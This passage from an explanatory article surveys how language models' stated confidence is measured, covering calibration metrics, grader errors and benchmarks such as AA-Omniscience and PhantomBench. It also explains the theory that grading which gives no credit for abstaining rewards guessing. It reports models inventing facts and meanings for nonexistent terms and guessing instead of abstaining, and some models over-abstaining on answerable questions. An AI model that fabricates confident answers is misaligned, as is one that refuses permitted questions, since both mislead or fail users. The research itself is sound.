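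Small samples make ECE too high on average. Chance pushes the accuracy in each bin above or below its true value, and ECE counts both as error. If the corrected model's true accuracies were exactly 75% and 60%, its ECE would still average about 0.05 over many sets of 100 questions. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.11 with ten bins of ten answers each and a true accuracy of 75% in every bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of answers.

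Researchers should therefore check whether chance alone could explain a result. Dimitriadis and colleagues' diagrams include bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's results would usually fall from the diagonal. In the example, if the answers at 90% confidence had a 90% chance of being right, 45 or fewer right answers out of 60 would occur less than once in a thousand tests, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the overconfidence. The evidence for discrimination is much weaker, because a gap as large as the one between 75% and 60% would appear about once in ten tests even if both groups were equally accurate.

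### Wrong answer keys and automatic graders

Every score so far depends on correct grading, which is hard for open questions because a right answer can take many forms. The strictest automatic method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list of correct answers.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested how exact-match grading affects confidence scores. They had two models answer questions and state their confidence, then used exact-match grades to choose the best way of rescaling that confidence. People then graded 141 answers that had played no part in the choice. Exact match had rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen rescaling improved the Brier score by 0.239 under exact-match grades but worsened it by 0.103 under human grades. With a confidence cut-off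 of 80%, it would have withheld 57 more right answers per hundred and only 8 more wrong ones. In a repeat with new questions, the loss shrank to 0.017, which could be due to chance.

In the example, suppose the answer key rejects a right answer that the model gave at 90% confidence. The Brier penalty for that answer rises from 0.01 to 0.81, an increase of 0.80. At the corrected confidence of 75%, the penalty rises from 0.0625 to 0.5625, an increase of 0.50. The grading mistake therefore favors the lower figure by 0.30, twice the difference in confidence. A mistake on an answer given at 60% doesn't affect the comparison, because the correction leaves that confidence unchanged. The effect of grading mistakes therefore depends on which answers the grader gets wrong, as well as how many.

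Many researchers now use a second language model as the grader. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Only 6 used human grading, and only 14 of the other 61 checked their grades against human ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists systematic errors in language-model graders, including sensitivity to the wording of the instructions and the order of the material.

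A model that grades from an incomplete answer key also tends to repeat the key's mistakes. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that were wrong according to a key but that people judged right. On a scale from 0 to 1, model graders given only the key gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Graders also given facts retrieved from Wikipedia gave them average scores of 0.65 to 0.78.

Bad grading lowers the scores of the best confidence measures the most. Ilia and Aziz had people grade 100 answers for each combination of model and question set, then compared seven confidence measures under human and automatic grades. For one model on trivia questions, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grades. It was 0.11 lower on average with good automatic graders and 0.22 lower with mediocre ones. The scores of the worst measures fell little, and some measures appeared to improve.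 In one case, bad graders raised an AUROC of 0.49 by 0.31.

A sample of human grades can repair some of this damage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it to estimate the grader's sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. Then

accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

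A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will accept about 63.7% of the example model's answers, and the formula recovers the true 69%. Correcting the ECE this way requires separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity for each confidence level, unless the grader's error rates are the same at every level. Ilia and Aziz found that grading errors are often related to confidence.

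Even random grading errors can make a model abstain far more often than it should. *IntroConformal* (2026) presents a method for setting a confidence cut-off for a model that describes images, so that few false claims get through. Flipping 15% of the grades at random made the model look less reliable than it was, so the method set a stricter cut-off and abstention rose from 25% to 77%.

### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

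Researchers often rank models by ECE or Brier score and call the model with the lower score better calibrated. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences in accuracy distort these rankings. If two models state 90% confidence in every answer, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, even though they express confidence in the same way.

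The same effect appears when confidence varies. Let m₁ be a model's average confidence in its right answers, m₀ its average confidence in its wrong ones, and a its accuracy. If the model is overconfident in every bin,

ECE = m₀ − a(1 − m₁ + m₀)

In the example, m₁ is 0.796 and m₀ is 0.745. If a model had the same pattern of confidence on right answers and on wrong ones but was only 50% accurate, its ECE would be 0.27 instead of 0.09.

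Yang and colleagues propose three controlled comparisons, which they call accuracy-controlled evaluation, or ACE. (Adaptive calibration error has the same abbreviation but is unrelated.)

- **Instance-aligned:** Keep only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. In their tests, this typically kept 78% of the questions.
- **Distribution-aligned:** Keep every question, but reweight the more accurate model's answers to match the other's accuracy. To bring the example model from 69% down to 50%, each right answer gets a weight of 50/69 and each wrong one 50/31.
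- **Candidate-aligned:** Put both models' answers in a shared pool, and have each model state its confidence in all of them.

They compared eight pairs of models or settings on five question sets, with three ways of obtaining confidence, for 120 comparisons in total. In one comparison, a large Llama model had a much lower ECE than a small one (0.33 against 0.51). After distribution alignment, the large model's ECE was slightly higher (0.52 against 0.47). Instance alignment also reversed the order, but candidate alignment did not.

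At least one of the three controls reversed the ECE ranking in 86 of the 120 comparisons, but both the original gap and the reversed gap were too large to be due to chance in only 31 of those. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies were within 10 percentage points of each other.

The controls can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. The corrected model is perfectly calibrated at 75% and 60%, but reweighting its answers to an accuracy of 50% raises its ECE from 0 to 0.19, because right answers count for less while the model's confidence in each answer stays the same. Instance alignment tends to have the same effect on the stronger model, since most of the questions it drops are ones that only that model got right. A reversal therefore does not prove that the stronger model's confidence figures are less trustworthy. For someone who wants to take a model's confidence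 at face value, the relevant measure is its ordinary ECE on the kind of questions they ask. The controls are more useful for finding out why one model's ECE is lower, and especially whether a stronger model is more confident than a weaker one on questions that both get wrong.

Another approach matches questions by difficulty instead of by outcome. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* compares models' results in African languages with those on hard English questions. One of its measures of difficulty is based on other models' performance, so a model's own mistakes do not affect which questions are classed as hard.

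### Which scores to report

A test should report accuracy, signed overconfidence, the Brier score and AUROC. Accuracy shows how often the model is right, and signed overconfidence shows how much to discount its stated confidence. A model can't improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence, and AUROC exposes a model that gives 69% confidence for every answer. A reliability diagram, with the number of answers behind each point, shows where the errors lie, and any ECE should be reported with the bins used to calculate it. If the model can abstain, the test should also report its error rate at one or two levels of coverage.

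Evaluators need to report margins of error for all of these figures and check the grading against a sample graded by humans. When they compare models, they should report average confidence separately for right and wrong answers, so that readers can tell whether a model has a lower ECE because its confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones or only because it gets more answers right.

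## What tests of current models show

To test a model's confidence, some researchers have it state a probability with each answer. Others tell it to abstain when unsure, then count the wrong answers that remain. Forecasting contests use questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorized the outcome. Developers replace their models quickly, so most published tests of stated confidence cover models that are no longer the newest.

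### Hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, committing to their analysis in advance. The models were overconfident by 9 percentage points on average, but a reader can't correct for this by subtracting 9 points from a model's confidence in every answer, because the error varied between question sets. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, the models were overconfident and answered only 59% of questions correctly on average. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all except the smallest model were underconfident.

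Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when accuracy falls more than confidence as questions get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 95% on an easy test to 55% on a hard one, but its confidence falls only from 90% to 75%. The model is 5 points underconfident on the easy test and 20 points overconfident on the hard one. Any figure for average overconfidence therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were.

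Logic puzzles and science trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A wider margin makes the same question easier.

Nobody has to wait for anyone to die to score the answers. US government life tables list the probability q_i that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the true probability that it is right is

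p = Σ S_i q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the probability that the person lives to age i, given the age already reached. As an invented example, suppose a woman has reached 100 and the chance of dying is 35% at every age from then on. A guess of 101 with a margin of one year covers ages 100, 101 and 102. Its chance of being right is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.65² × 0.35, or about 73%, so a well-calibrated model would state 73%.

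Five of the models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models.

| Models | Average confidence | Average chance of being right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 |
| Chat | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 |

The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed almost as well as anyone could. They differed mainly in confidence. Their accuracy was too similar for the gap to come from the distortion that affects calibration rankings of stronger and weaker models.

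The hard-easy effect appeared here too. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their chance of being right was 92.0%. The effect was much stronger in chat models than in reasoning models. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model, became almost one point more overconfident for every point of added difficulty, because its confidence hardly changed. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the increase was only 0.05 points.

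Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, since most of the chat models were also older, and several were smaller. LifeEval also makes difficulty easy to see, because a one-year margin is harder than a 20-year one. The difficulty of a question about an obscure acronym is less obvious, so good results on LifeEval may not carry over to such questions.

The researchers' data cleaning may also have affected the results. They kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable response, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 responses with hedges such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because their plan had no rule for scoring them, though a reader might have found those responses the most useful.

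### Private questions and one human volunteer

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, covers somewhat newer models. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers wrote themselves and keep private so that developers can't train on them. There are 50 of each type:

- **Spatial reasoning:** where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
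- **Precise calculation:** problems in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- **Word lookup:** the fifth word of a particular chapter of a Harry Potter novel.
- **Unknowable facts:** the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

Fifteen models answered every question three times and stated a probability for each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest (best) Brier score, 0.103, against 0.1875 for random guessing at 25% confidence. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and would have done better by stating 50% for every answer. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, and it was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-lookup questions.

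Flash-Lite was also one of the newest Google models in the test, and it did worse than models from the previous generation. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 on its low reasoning setting, 0.117 on standard and 0.121 on high.

The human score of 0.105 would have placed third, but it comes from a single volunteer, so it cannot show how people in general compare with models. The volunteer also worked under different conditions from the models, with internet access and one minute per question.

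The volunteer knew fewer answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview but was better at telling which ones were doubtful. Gemini got 82.7% of the questions right. Stating 82.7% confidence on every question would have scored 0.143, and the model's varying confidence improved on that by 0.040. The volunteer got 70.5% right, for which the same constant-confidence method would have scored 0.208, and improved on that by 0.103.

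On the unknowable questions, the better models usually stated 25% confidence but were right much more often than that. The researchers count this as mild underconfidence. It may also mean that some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, in which case those questions were not entirely unknowable.

### Answering or abstaining

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures whether models abstain when they should. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no web search and are told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right figure is 24.8, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

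The two main scores are

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstained on every question would score 0. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so such a model would have ranked fourth. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 on its high setting answered more questions correctly (39% against 36%) but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest.

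The company has since revised the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. It drops those that had become too easy and the 600 that the company had published, and it adds new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the difference between the earlier best net score of 4.8 and the current best of 67 does not show how much models have improved. But most models score lower on the new version than on the old one, which suggests that the questions did not become easier and that the progress is real.

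Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the live results page, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The model answered about 12% of questions wrongly, which is the difference between the two figures. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 57%. If it abstained on all of the other 9%, about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong.

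Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on the page, about 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in overall performance partly to fewer hallucinations. A low rate alone doesn't show how much a model knows, but Argon's maximum accuracy can be estimated from the rankings. The three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all come from settings of Claude Fable 5.2, so Argon's net score is at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means Argon answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly.

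The same upper limit applies to Carbon, which also has a lower limit. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon's hallucination rate is the lowest among models that got at least 45% right. The table shows these published figures and the shares calculated from them. Its last column counts every question that a model answered neither correctly nor incorrectly as an abstention.

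| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Neither | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% | 4% | 2–5% |

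The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model either gets wrong or declines. It is easy to misread as the chance that an answer is wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate for its time, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has more than twice that rate, yet about seven in eight of its answers are right. Its rate is high because it answers so many questions correctly that few are left in the denominator, and it guesses at more than half of those. A model can also get a low rate by declining most questions. The third-lowest rate on the live page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

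On 100 questions of this difficulty, Claude Fable 5.2 would give 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, with nothing to distinguish them except any doubt expressed in the wording. Gemini 4 Carbon would give only one or two wrong answers but would leave 33 to 53 questions without a full answer. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts k, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12k. Carbon scores 45 − 2.3k at the bottom of its accuracy range and 66 − 1.4k at the top. Carbon scores higher once k exceeds a threshold between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on its accuracy. The net score sets k at 1, so Claude scores higher on it.

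A trivia player might reasonably prefer the model that answers more questions, but a pharmacist who can look up whatever the model declines to answer would be better off with the one that rarely guesses wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the same low hallucination rate as Carbon, so it also suits users like the pharmacist, though how often it would decline depends on its accuracy.

Artificial Analysis publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two groups differed by an average of 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers had trained on the published ones.

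### Terms that do not exist

Three chatbots invented meanings for PGGB, which is a real acronym. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) instead asked models about more than 60,000 terms and names that don't refer to anything. A program made them by recombining parts of real ones, producing drug names such as "Clutterine" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash". The researchers discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about the remaining terms is a hallucination, so the test needs no answer key.

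The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 6% of the time when asked whether a made-up term existed, and 42% of the time when asked what the term meant. People normally ask what an unfamiliar term means, which is the wording that produced more failures, so asking first whether the term exists is a simple precaution.

Newer or larger models were not reliably better. On the question about meaning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 33% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed 37% of the time. The Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters failed more often than the one with 14 billion.

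Few people ask about terms that a program invented, but tests with these terms also give some indication of how models handle rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of terms, abstention on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real terms, but at only 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

A response that declines to answer a question can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses and found a false claim about something related in 11 of them. One model said that the Delta Air train crash was not widely known, then described a made-up collision at Los Angeles airport.

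Some models abstain on invented terms because they abstain on many questions, including answerable ones. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tested for this by mixing unanswerable questions with answerable ones. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, declined all 213 unanswerable questions but also 36% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5-9B distinguished between the two better, declining 92% of the unanswerable questions and 6% of the answerable ones, but it answered fewer than half of the answerable questions correctly.

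These figures may overstate how well the models recognize questions they can't answer. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences could tell the unanswerable questions from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, and the models may have used the same cues. Their stated confidence was also poorly calibrated. On the questions they answered, all nine models in the study had an expected calibration error (ECE) of at least 0.26. The largest model had 24 billion parameters, so the result does not extend to the leading commercial models.

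### Tests with web search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, but most of these tests switch search off. Jackson and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, it has to understand an acronym to look it up efficiently. A model that misjudges what it knows may also not search when it should.

Search seems to help with made-up terms. Jung and Gonen noticed that the web versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often declined to answer questions about them, probably because the search found nothing. They did not measure how often this happened. They expect less benefit for rare terms that return a few matches, for languages other than English, and in workplaces such as hospitals, where privacy rules may prevent searching.

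Developers' own tests measure accuracy with search more than confidence. Google DeepMind (2025) tested 15 models on its FACTS benchmark, whose four parts cover answering with web search, answering from memory, using supplied documents and using supplied images. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, 68.8%. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made 55% fewer errors with search and 35% fewer from memory. The benchmark scores accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is less confident when a search fails to find the answer.

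### Forecasting contests

A forecast of a future event expresses a level of confidence, and the event's outcome can't have been in the training data. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly runs contests between professional forecasters and bots, programs that use language models to make predictions. In the spring 2026 contest, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions about events in the following months.

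*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
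| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The improvement since spring could also be due to chance, but the change since mid-2025 is large.

The close result holds only for a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Each bot combines a language model with whatever its builder adds, so the model behind a high-scoring bot might not give equally good probabilities in an ordinary chat.

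A second contest gives a similar but less certain result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it must estimate how they would have done on later questions. It notes that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

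Some of the questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and that price is already a good forecast. *The copier line*, a critique of the contest, finds that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copied the price would therefore have outscored most forecasters on those questions without making any judgment of its own.

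### What the tests leave out

The newest models' stated confidence has been tested less than their knowledge. ConfidenceBench includes models only up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and AA-Omniscience covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 but does not collect probabilities. Artificial Analysis, which runs AA-Omniscience, may already have some of the missing data. It has every model state its confidence along with its answer on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard questions, but it reports only accuracy scores for that test.

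All of these tests except PhantomBench, which uses plain questions, also include instructions for dealing with doubt, either a request for a probability or an option to abstain. Most people who use a chatbot give it no such instructions. Meng and colleagues found that rewording the instructions alone could change a model's combined score for answering and abstaining by 16 percentage points, so a model that abstains well in a test may guess more in everyday use.

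Most of the questions are in English and have one short answer. That excludes long explanations that mix true and false claims, advice that depends on the user's circumstances, and questions on which experts disagree.

Test questions are also harder than many that people ask. Artificial Analysis removes questions that most leading models can answer, because those no longer help to distinguish between the models. Given the hard-easy effect, a model that is overconfident on such a test may be well calibrated or underconfident on everyday questions. A model with a good record on common subjects can also become overconfident when someone asks about a rare disease or a local bylaw, which is more dangerous.

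## Why models guess, and how scoring can discourage it

Models often guess even when a test tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong, as most did on AA-Omniscience in 2025. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to both stages of training. Pretraining produces a model that fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text, and developers then tune and select models using tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, released a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in Nature in April 2026.

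### Writing true statements and recognizing them

The argument about pretraining compares writing a valid statement with deciding whether a given statement is valid. A language model can do both. It assigns a probability to any text, so one can read a high probability as "valid" and a low one as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that a model bad at recognizing valid statements must also write false ones.

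The analysis starts with a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid (V) or an error (E). The training text follows a probability distribution p and is assumed to contain no errors. Real training text does contain errors, which would only lead the model to make more of them. Pretraining produces a base model, which has had no post-training and has its own distribution p̂.

The recognition test draws half its examples from the training distribution and half at random from the errors. The model classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

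err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test examples that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** covers only the texts above the cut-off. It is the gap between their total probability in the model and their total probability in the training distribution.

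To illustrate the bound, suppose the set has 365 statements, each giving a different birthday for the same person, so one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information about the person gives each statement a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as invalid. Its only mistake is on the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No statement is above the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

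The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. Above it, the misclassified texts are errors. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Below the cut-off, the misclassified texts are valid. If δ is small, the model writes texts from below the cut-off about as often as they occur in the training distribution. It writes each valid text there with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of its output, and everything else it writes from below the cut-off must be an error.

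### Facts that appear only once

Recognizing valid statements is easy when they follow a pattern, as spelling does, and impossible when the facts are arbitrary and missing from the training text. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues connect the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the text.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of these mentions are the only one for that person. The singleton rate is then 20%. This rate also estimates the chance that the next mention would be of somebody new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that answers these questions can only guess, and nearly all its guesses will be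 wrong, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of birthdays that appear once in the training text indicates how many others are missing from it. The model doesn't necessarily get the ones that appear once wrong, since it may have memorized them.

Training cannot depend on a birthday that is missing from the training text, so in their proof Kalai and colleagues treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training ended. The model's classifications of those birthdays are right only half the time on average. The factor of 2 in the bound cancels that half, leaving the full share of unseen questions.

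The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance and is large unless N is very large. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is only about 8% for a million examples, but 18% for 100 million. The bound can't be raised much, because a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it sees and guesses the others at random has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

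A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Most country capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned many times, in reference lists and on web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

The theory extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which did not cover questions or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2024 bound becomes uninformative without a further assumption about probabilities, once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the link between hallucination, singleton rate and calibration.

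### Why a calibrated base model must err

The term δ measures a narrower kind of calibration than agreement between confidence and accuracy. It shows only whether texts above a single cut-off are as common in the model's output as in the training distribution.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. If the model gave too little or too much total probability to the texts above the cut-off, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss. The slope of the loss under this rescaling has magnitude δ, so a model whose loss can't be lowered this way has a δ of zero. When δ is small, the bound makes errors unavoidable wherever valid statements are hard to recognize.

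A model can avoid errors by abstaining. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, checks the bound on a model that always writes "I don't know". Suppose the training text gives the person's birthday 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 100% instead of 10%, so δ is 0.9. It misclassifies only the true date, which is 45% of the test. The bound is 0.9 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is below zero, so it allows a model that makes no errors.

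Not every system that answers questions has to hallucinate. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a model should be poorly calibrated after post-training. They mean calibration in the sense of δ, so a trustworthy chatbot can still state its confidence accurately. For example, if it withholds every answer it is less than 80% sure of, its output no longer has the same mix of texts as its training data, but its confidence in the answers it gives can still match their accuracy.

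In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities for options A to D on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated. They became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred responses. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, followed four families of small open models through post-training and found a similar change. When developers trained the models on preferences between pairs of answers, overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

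Neither result means that post-training taught the models to abstain, because the questions required them to choose an option. A model must have a large δ to avoid errors, but it can lose its calibration and still keep guessing.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A model with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

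Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave abstentions no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with some factual errors, so "I don't know" may score below a hallucination.

These scores matter because developers use them to choose training data and methods, and to decide which model to release. A change that makes a model more cautious can look like a loss of ability. In Kalai and colleagues' run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right, while o4-mini, which rarely abstained, got 20.6%. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it was more cautious, not because it knew less. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess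 if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold t, the examiner sets L/(1 + L) equal to t and solves for the penalty:

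L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer at the first two thresholds and abstain at 0.9. (The preprint gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a misprint that would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The net score in AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A threshold of 99%, which might be appropriate when an error would be dangerous, requires a penalty of 99.

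Examiners can create the same incentive by giving credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. A model that gets 75% credit for abstaining should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

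### Stating the rule in the question

Test designers have long used error penalties, but usually without stating them in the prompt. A model then has to guess how cautious to be, and the best level of caution for one penalty is wrong for another. Kalai and colleagues propose open-rubric evaluation, in which the prompt states how errors and abstentions are scored. One model can then do well under every penalty by guessing when errors aren't penalized and abstaining when the penalty is high. They suggest adding such rules to established benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore.

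The preprint proposed stating a confidence threshold but did not test the idea. The Nature version introduces the term "open rubric" and adds an experiment with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The experiment compares each model's ordinary answers with those that remain after a simple consistency check. The model answers twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first; otherwise it abstains. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

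| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

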